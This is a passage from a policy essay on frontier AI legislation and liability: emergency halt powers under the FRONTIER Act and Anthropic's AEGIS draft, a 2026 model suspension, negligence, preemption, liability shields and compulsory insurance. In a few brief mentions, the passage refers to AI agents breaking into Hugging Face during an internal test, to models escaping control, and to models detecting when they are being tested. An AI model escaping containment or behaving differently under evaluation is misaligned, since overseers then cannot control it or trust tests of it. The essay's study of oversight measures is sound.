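The secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, before completing a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can be narrow, such as by barring certain users or allowing release only with a particular safeguard. It normally also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million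 a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the secretary must make a written finding and give reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of the provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. Courts can review a final order, but until one is issued they can hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. A mistaken or malicious secretary could therefore stop a company's best model for more than a month.

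Under AEGIS, any halt would first require an order from a federal judge in Washington, DC, and only the Commerce Department could ask for one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the threatened harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
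| Sources of danger | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
| Reach | Development, release and internal use | Release and internal use |
| Outside reviewers | Licensed | Registered |
| Reviewer's deadline for an urgent warning | 72 hours after finding the risk | 72 hours after completing the assessment |

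The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, also quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that AEGIS appears to stop states from halting models themselves while making it very hard for the federal government to do so, and Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to the department's opinion. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

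Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to stop a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that courts already act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about abuse, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. Bullock also thinks weakening the power might make sense if the executive branch cannot be trusted with it.

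Mowshowitz answers that the halt should come before the argument, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. He points out that the workplace law also lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. This suggests a compromise in which the secretary could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after perhaps a week unless a judge extended it. That would protect developers from a long political suspension and the public while lawyers prepared their case.

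### The suspension of June 2026

The government has already halted access to frontier models without such a statute. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had awkwardly resorted to an export law to stop them.

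Export law is an odd tool for this because it controls which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. The main question about a dangerous model is what it could do and which safeguards would make it acceptable. A model that can attack a power network is just as dangerous if an American uses it. Mowshowitz thinks the suspension permanently damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology. After a few months, it is hard to judge whether the damage is permanent, but a foreign hospital or bank would reasonably hesitate to depend on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

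FRONTIER would have required the secretary to give a reason and say what Anthropic had to do to resume. It might not have ended the suspension sooner, because a hearing can take longer than the 18 days the restrictions lasted. A request to withdraw the order would have been quicker, since the secretary has to answer within 14 days.

The bill would also prevent officials from improvising again, because its emergency order would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. AEGIS reportedly includes a similar ban on action by other agencies, but Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, Anthropic's own bill might allow a repeat of what happened in June.

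### Would a halt come too late?

The sharpest criticism of both bills concerns the word "imminent". FRONTIER would require reports of many events that hurt nobody, including any loss of control of a frontier model, so the government would have heard about the Hugging Face break-in within about three days of OpenAI realising what had happened. But *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for letting officials see a lot while allowing them to act only on large events. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the thresholds in AEGIS.

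FRONTIER's text may allow the secretary to act earlier. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this means the risk must be present, but the disaster can be some way off. The secretary could therefore halt a model that terrorists could use to make a pathogen, even if no terrorist was known to be trying. But a cautious official or a sceptical judge might well read "imminent" in its everyday sense, a doubt that Congress could easily remove.

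The choice of reading matters. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost society $500 million in lost benefits and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. The halt is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe. An official who waited until catastrophe was more likely than not would require a chance a thousand times higher.

An order to halt a model also does little once the developer has published its weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep running their copies even if the company complies. For these models, intervention is useful only before release.

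An approval system would intervene before a model is released. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An earlier congressional plan, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would have required a licence for release and allowed open publication only for low-risk models. Doubt about a model's risks counts against release under a licensing system, whereas a government using an emergency power has to prove its case while the model is running.

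Requiring approval before release can delay useful models along with dangerous ones if testers are slow. It also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are meant to apply earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and let the government block models that testers found unsafe. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop stronger ones.

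Nobody has to prove anything to start a fixed wait. It gives evaluators two or three months with the model before the model speeds up the next round of research, and it delays every developer equally. But it also delays safe models, and an official would still need the power to extend the wait if the evaluators found something alarming.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes developers can make AI safe. A permanent ban would avoid the need to detect danger in time, but legislators would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know when it was about to break the law.

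### Where the bills stand

The House sent FRONTIER to two committees in July and had done nothing more with it by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House then broke for the midterm elections. AEGIS was still an early, private draft in November, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

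Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said in September that a large part of the senators' motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that self-improving AI could cause human extinction. The senators had a draft by October and were later reported to be close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, summarising Punchbowl's reporting, says that Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

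Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a separate, comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The case against prescribing safety

Officials know less than developers about how frontier models work. That favours liability only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause, and they mostly don't expect to pay for a catastrophe. Verifiers with access to a company's records would also narrow the gap in knowledge, and some useful rules require little expertise in how a model works. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, and officials can see the need for this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

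Verifiers cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the risks were poorly understood and that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but also that mature methods could take decades to develop. He recommended that companies publish rough safety commitments early and improve them as they learn, much as they do with their products. A legislature can similarly require the best available tests now and revise them often, but it has to accept that some early rules will look foolish in hindsight.

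Weil warns that disagreement about how dangerous AI is may also produce rules that are too weak or too strict. Conditional rules avoid part of this problem. A law could require military-grade protection of a model's weights only once tests show that the model can help design a new biological weapon. People who doubt that any model will reach that point should expect the rule to cost very little, and people who fear that one will would get the protection when it matters. The two sides would still have to agree on the test. That is a narrower question than the probability of human extinction, but it is difficult because models can often detect that they are being tested.

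Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws covering models above a certain computing threshold may suit today's models but not next year's. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, as well as on its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems, as the law does with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

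FRONTIER handles this problem well for testing methods but badly for the threshold that decides which companies it covers. It leaves testing methods to verifiers, who must plan how to keep them up to date and can lose their licences if the methods become obsolete. But although the bill sorts developers by revenue and spending, it covers only companies whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and the June framework behind AEGIS starts at 10²⁵ operations and calls for a review at least once a year, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. FRONTIER should at least let the under secretary lower the threshold too.

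Companies may also capture the agency that is supposed to control them. The risk is real, since Anthropic has drafted its own bill and its objections apparently helped stall another. Meta put $65 million into politics before the midterms, although it later withdrew $25 million. A large developer might support expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. FRONTIER limits that danger by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest companies. It also requires yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each final order and giving state attorneys general a role would help too. None of these protections is complete, which is a good reason to keep the courts open to victims whom a captured agency has failed.

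Finally, a company may do only what a rule requires. Weil says that prescriptive rules give companies little reason to do more, and that approval does little to keep them investing in safety afterwards. One sign of this is that Anthropic, as Mowshowitz notes, wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its main policy. This suggests that a company may treat its legal filing as a formality even when it takes safety seriously elsewhere.

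Liability can correct this for ordinary harms, because a company that merely complies may still have to pay. Amodei's November essay calls for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone" and rejects the idea that compliance should protect a company from lawsuits. For harms too large to pay for, the threat of a lawsuit adds little, so the rule itself has to become stricter over time. A verifier who checks every six months whether the precautions are still good enough does this better than a fixed list of tests, but only if somebody can make the company act on the findings.

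## How statutes strengthen, limit or replace lawsuits

Safety statutes also affect what victims can recover in court. In the bottling plant case, a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a criminal uses it to build a worm that burns out $400,000 worth of the plant's motors, and the plant's owner sues the developer. Depending on its terms, a statute might help the owner prove that the developer was careless or bar the suit entirely.

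### When the developer has broken a safety rule

Suppose the developer promised in its published framework to test every model for hacking ability, then skipped the test. That violates SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue for the fine, but the owner can use the violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a defendant broke a statute designed to prevent the sort of harm it caused, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se. California courts presume that such a defendant was negligent unless it shows that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

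A plaintiff can rely on a statute only if it was aimed at the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner ignored a rule that required pens for animals on deck, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the customer could not rely on the rule because its purpose was to stop disease from spreading.

SB 53 could cause the plant's owner similar trouble because it concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the worm did $2 billion of damage across the country, the damage to the motors was part of the harm the legislature meant to prevent. If it reached only a few factories, the developer can argue that the statute is irrelevant to the case. A legislature could settle this by stating that its safety rules protect anyone an AI model physically harms,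 whatever the total damage.

Breaking the statute proves only that the developer was careless. The owner still has to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted on it. Many violations of a disclosure law would not help the owner at all. For example, a developer that publishes a model report three weeks late has broken SB 53, but the delay did not cause the motors to burn out. Rules that require a particular precaution are therefore much more useful to victims than rules that require a document.

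Even so, the extra damages could deter a developer more than the fine does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worm burns out motors at 1,000 plants, causing $400 million in total losses, and that the skipped test raises the owners' chance of winning in court from 30% to 60%. The developer's expected damages rise by $120 million, which is 120 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

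### A duty of care written by legislators

California came close to a broader rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered three factors, none of them conclusive: how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of its rivals.

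Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the general duty of care and required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Violations of this kind of rule are easier to identify, but the company decides most of what the rule requires of it.

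SB 1047 would have helped the plant's owner less than its reputation suggests, because it left enforcement to the attorney general and negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care. Its main change would have been to let the state go to court over an imminent threat to public safety, before any motors burnt out.

The idea returned in the Senate in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and to send in government auditors. The senators were also discussing a clause to stop states from enforcing their own laws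 on some AI risks. A federal duty of care could help the plant's owner, since state courts sometimes use federal safety rules as the standard of care. But if the clause restricting state laws covered damages suits, the owner would be unable to sue and so could not benefit from the federal standard.

### Bills that would make it easier to sue

Some bills would give victims a new claim rather than help them prove an existing one. Rhode Island's SB 358 would do this, but only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen the wrongdoing. It would not help the owner in this version of the case, because the criminal intended the wrongdoing. It would help if the worm had escaped from one of the developer's own tests. The owner would then have to prove that a person who did what the AI did would have committed a tort, but would not have to identify a precaution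 the developer should have taken.

Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and many people doubt that an AI system can intend anything. Under SB 358, Weil explains, an AI system would be presumed to have the intent a jury would infer from the same conduct by a human, unless the developer can rebut the presumption. This would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where no person at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

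The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, covers misuse. It would settle whether a frontier model is a product or a service by declaring it a product, even if customers reach it only over the internet. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the model was defective, but the court would have to consider how well the developer had tested it and protected it against foreseeable misuse.

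The bill handles models whose files anyone can download especially well. If a hobbyist had removed the safeguards before the criminal used the model, the developer could escape liability only by proving that the hobbyist's changes were the main cause of the damage and that it could not reasonably have foreseen them. This defense would seldom succeed, because people routinely strip safeguards from published models. The bill would also let the owner collect the full $400,000 from any company that helped cause the damage, which could then seek contributions from the others. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to its business customers.

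Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If these records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Developers would then have less reason to skip tests to avoid creating evidence. In the earlier testing example, the developer ran the test only if skipping it gave victims more than about a 53% chance of winning, and the rule could well push the chance above that. But the assumption would apply only to whether the model was defective. The owner would still have to prove that the defect caused the damage, which is the hardest part of the case.

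Congress has similar proposals. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's nearly 300-page draft, the Trump America AI Act, would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In many states, a plaintiff claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Blackburn's draft would waive this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", so the plant's owner could avoid hiring experts to show how a frontier model should have been designed.

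Blackburn's draft would also cover financial harm, so the café that had no bottles to sell that week would have a much better claim than it does under existing negligence law. This is generous to victims but could be very expensive, because one stopped factory can cost thousands of other businesses some revenue. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the draft, notes that federal and state attorneys general could sue as well as private plaintiffs, and that small developers may struggle to defend themselves against several suits at once.

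On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat proposed another draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Grande reports.

All these bills would raise the chance that victims sue and win, but none would give a developer more money to pay damages. This limits the bills' effect on the largest risks. In the earlier illustration of a $1 trillion accident, the firm spent less than a quarter of what it should have spent on care, even when every suit succeeded.

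### If the plant were in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the developer disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. This second presumption is similar to negligence per se.

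The directive also helps victims when the technology is too complicated for an outsider to explain. When a victim finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the court presumes what the victim cannot prove if the victim shows it is likely. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability for a defective product. But a developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence could matter for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

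None of this would help the plant's owner. Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, and it excludes property used only for work. If an overheating motor burnt a worker, the worker could claim under the directive, but the company would have to sue over the damage to the motor under national negligence law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the company by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's proven carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. That leaves businesses with much weaker remedies than consumers, although a worm that attacks infrastructure would do most of its initial damage to businesses.

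### When the developer has obeyed every rule

Suppose instead that the developer ran the promised test, published the results and met every legal requirement. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat such compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law likewise treats a product that breaks a safety rule as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, but treats compliance as evidence that a jury can weigh alongside the other evidence.

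In the plant's case, the jury might learn that the test showed the model could write worms and that the developer released it anyway because no rule required it to act on a bad result. The jury could reasonably decide that a careful company would have added a filter. But if an expert regulator had studied the same filter and decided against requiring it, compliance would be a good reason to find for the developer. Courts can distinguish between these cases only if compliance remains evidence, because the developer would win both if it were a complete defence.

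Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may choose to make compliance a complete defence, but they advise caution. The earlier two-firm illustration supports that advice, since a low standard combined with a complete defence led to a worse result than no standard.

### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join. In return for taking more care, those that joined would gain more certainty through a safe harbour, which would protect them from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model as long as they met stated conditions.

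The plant's owner could then sue only the criminal, who has vanished. If the worm had escaped from a test, the owner could still sue the developer, because no customer would have misused the model. Ball's proposal would also not affect civil rights and consumer protection claims, because it is mainly about physical harm and property loss.

Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly to frontier AI, and wants several certifiers to try different methods. Certifiers could also pass safety information between developers, whom antitrust law discourages from talking to each other directly. Protecting developers from lawsuits over misuse is sensible, since it is often hard to say how much of a crime is a model's fault. But misuse also includes some of the worst possible outcomes, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. Certifiers may also compete for clients by being lenient,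 a danger Ball acknowledges and includes safeguards against.

Ball's scheme offers developers protection from lawsuits if they accept a certifier's demands. A developer that thinks courts will rarely hold it responsible for what criminals do has little reason to take that offer. Bills that make it easier to sue over misuse would therefore make the scheme more attractive to developers, even though the bills expand liability and the scheme limits it.

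The White House has proposed protecting developers without requiring certification. Its legislative framework of March 2026 asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. States could still enforce their general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection, so it is unclear whether the plant's negligence claim would survive. If it did not, the developer would gain immunity without having to take any safety measures in return.

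In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) warned about federal preemption, comparing it to the statute that stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Courts read that statute broadly, and Carson blames it for removing platforms' incentive to design for children's safety. The comparison fits the White House proposal well because the proposal, like the statute, would protect companies from the consequences of their users' conduct. It fits bills that expressly preserve lawsuits less well.

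### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for much larger harms. The shield covered "critical harms", the bill's term for the largest disasters, and applied if developers had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which requires disclosure and audits.

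Under SB 3444, a careless developer could have owed less for a larger disaster. If the worm burnt out the motors of 50 plants and did $20 million of damage, the owners could sue for negligence as usual. If it killed 200 people and did $20 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing unless the victims proved recklessness. This would protect even a developer with $50 billion, enough to compensate everyone.

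The bill's liability shield would weaken incentives most for the wide range of harms that are disastrous for the public but that a rich company could still pay for. As the bill's defenders could point out, liability already deters the very largest catastrophes poorly, because no developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

Developers would have given up very little in exchange, because the largest ones already had to publish frameworks and model reports under SB 53. The recklessness condition is also weaker than it looks, because a developer is usually reckless only if it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that never tested its model for hacking ability would therefore be harder to sue than one that tested it and misjudged the result. A better bill would have withheld protection from any developer that skipped a reasonable test.

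### What the federal bills would do to state lawsuits

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. American tort law is mainly state law, so Congress could end the plant's claim entirely, but it has not done so for frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, the White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. The administration has also used political pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a state bill resembling SB 53 was "unfixable", and that the bill later died there.

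Companies want a single national AI law because states keep passing their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The complaint about differing state rules is fair for reporting forms and deadlines, but weaker for lawsuits. Weil points out that negligence law is much the same from state to state, and that strict liability sets no compliance steps that could differ, since it gives a company the same incentive everywhere to make its systems safe. States may still disagree about who should pay when a criminal misuses a model, and a developer cannot easily sell a different model in each state.

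The FRONTIER Act's effect on lawsuits depends on its ninth section, which bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Despite the word "new," the bar seems meant to cover laws already in force, since the same office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

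The section also has a savings clause, which lists what the statute leaves alone. The clause preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence, but it does not mention tort claims or common law, the law judges make in deciding cases. The omission matters because the section bars any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a cigarette case, the Supreme Court held that a similar ban on state "requirements" could block some damages claims, because having to pay damages forces a company to change its conduct much as a regulation does.

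The owner's main claim would probably still survive. A duty to run a hacking test or install a filter falls outside all three areas because it concerns the developer's own conduct. A claim that the developer should have warned people about the model's hacking ability is more likely to be barred, because it would require disclosing a catastrophic risk. So is a claim that a careful developer would have hired outside testers. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence preserving damages claims.

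The Great American AI Act, a draft that the same two sponsors released in June 2026, includes such a sentence. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would not affect common-law remedies, generally applicable laws, or rules on how companies release and use AI. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the draft preserves the common law "in full", so existing cases against Meta and OpenAI can continue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft could still displace the three states' frontier laws.

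The draft gives more protection to judge-made claims than to claims that state legislatures might create. Suppose a state made developers strictly liable for anything that escapes during training. Courts might treat that as a law specifically regulating development and refuse to apply it until the ban expired, while the owner's ordinary negligence claim went ahead. The table shows the likely results for several kinds of state law.

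| State law | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim over a missing test or filter | Probably survives | Survives |
| Negligence claim over a failure to warn of hacking ability | Doubtful | Survives |
| New statute making developers strictly liable for harm from released models | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| New statute making developers strictly liable for escapes during training | Probably survives | Probably barred |
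| SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties | Barred | Probably barred |
| Expiry of the ban | None | Three years |

Even an express savings clause may not protect every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car without an airbag argued that Honda should have installed one. Federal law preserved common-law claims, but the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that policy. The Court later allowed a claim over seat belts because the regulator in that case had not meant to protect the manufacturers' choice. A frontier developer could cite *Geier* in its defense if federal officials deliberately let companies choose their own tests. Congress should therefore add that federal rules are minimums and that awarding damages for failure to take a further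 precaution does not conflict with them.

This makes the warning of 203 state lawmakers more plausible. They wrote in June that the technology industry would almost certainly use the Great American AI Act's ban to ask courts to strike down state measures. Even if most of those challenges failed, they could take years, and a plaintiff with a $400,000 claim might have to settle for a low sum rather than litigate preemption through an appeal.

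Nathan Calvin objects that the AEGIS draft appears to stop states from halting models themselves. That objection concerns state power rather than private damages, so the plant's claim for money should be safer than the suits in which states ask judges to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models. Amodei says he wants to keep existing product liability rules alongside regulation. To do that reliably, AEGIS would need to explicitly preserve state damages claims and specify whether state courts may still issue injunctions.

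The FRONTIER Act's duties would apply only to companies whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but its ban would protect anyone who builds or trains an AI model. If a more efficient method produced an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, the developer would have no duties under the federal law, and a state could not require the developer to report an accident.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised summary that would largely solve this. Its "floor preemption" would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal bill does, while overriding weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". That is easy when a state sets a shorter reporting deadline, but harder when it requires fewer reports with more detail. Developers may also feel that they have accepted federal regulation without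 escaping state regulation. Still, a Democratic House is more likely to pass this version than the original.

### Deciding whether a shield is worth it

A liability shield can make the public safer if developers must meet a demanding enough standard to get it. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a developer's model causes $200 million of expected ordinary harm a year and $800 million of expected catastrophic harm. Courts make the developer pay for half the ordinary harm and none of the catastrophic harm, so it expects to owe $100 million. A strict certifier would require $80 million of precautions that halve both kinds of harm. Without a shield, the developer refuses because the precautions would save it only $50 million in damages. With a shield, it accepts because taking the precautions frees it from all $100 million. Harm falls by $500 million, so society gains $420 million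 after paying for the precautions.

A lenient certifier produces the opposite result. It charges $5 million, demands nothing new, and frees the developer from the same $100 million. Suppose fear of lawsuits had previously led the developer to spend $20 million on a monitoring team that prevented another $80 million of ordinary harm. Once the developer has a shield, it can disband the team, leaving society $65 million worse off. The quality of the certifier therefore matters much more than the idea of an exchange, and the government should be able to cancel a shield if it finds that the certifier was careless.

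A legislature could also require the $80 million of precautions without offering a shield. Society would gain the same $420 million, and the victims of the remaining misuse could still sue. A shield is worth offering only if the legislature can't get the requirement any other way, perhaps because it lacks the votes or because only certifiers can keep the standard up to date. Congress might reasonably accept a shield to obtain strong federal powers over catastrophic risk. It has much less reason to accept one in exchange for rules that developers already follow in California.

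Protection for a certified developer can also be narrower than immunity. A court could presume that the developer had been careful but let the plant's owner prove otherwise. Protection could cover only the dangers that the certifier had examined, and a developer that hid a bad test result could lose its protection. These limits would leave the developer with some of the uncertainty it was trying to escape, but they would give it a reason to deal with dangers that the certifier had missed.

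State lawsuits can continue even under strict federal regulation. The federal government alone regulates the safety of American nuclear plants, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under Oklahoma law over plutonium contamination. Congress had barred states from setting nuclear safety standards but expected people injured by radiation to keep suing under state law.

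## Compulsory insurance, liability caps and public compensation

A right to sue is worth little if the developer cannot pay. A legislature can address this in advance by forbidding a company to train or release a powerful model unless it holds enough insurance or capital to cover a large judgment. Most US states have similar rules for taxi firms, as Boomhower notes in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), and Congress has imposed one on nuclear plants since 1957.

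### How a premium brings a judgment forward

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a model that earns $150 million a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion accident. Without insurance, the developer can lose only the $50 billion it owns, so its expected loss from accidents is $50 million a year. That is less than the model earns, so the developer keeps it running. If the law requires the developer to insure the full $200 billion, an insurer will charge at least $200 million a year, making the model unprofitable.

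The premium also rewards care if the insurer can observe it. Suppose a precaution that costs $60 million a year would halve the risk. It would save an uninsured developer only $25 million, but it would save an insured one $100 million in premiums. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer took the precaution, insurance weakens the incentive to take care. The insured developer loses nothing in an accident and pays the same premium whatever it does, so it would skip even a $10 million precaution that it would have bought when uninsured. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer still bears, reduces this problem, which economists call moral hazard. With a $30 billion deductible, halving the risk is worth $15 million to the developer.

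According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers also monitor their customers, refuse claims from those who break the terms of a policy, and make cover depend on safety standards. An insurer of frontier AI could pay experts to try to break a developer's containment, demand better filters before renewing a policy, exclude models whose files anyone can download, or refuse to insure the company. If insurance is compulsory, a refusal blocks a release just as an official's order would. The insurer has good reason to be strict because its own money is at stake. But it doesn't have to explain its decisions to the public, and Trout also cites insurers that charged too little to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

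A law could let developers hold capital instead of buying insurance. The nuclear statute (text at OpenJurist) accepts self-insurance or other proof that an owner can pay. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, but it also leaves the company without an outside inspector, and very few companies could set aside $200 billion.

### Losses that arrive together and without precedent

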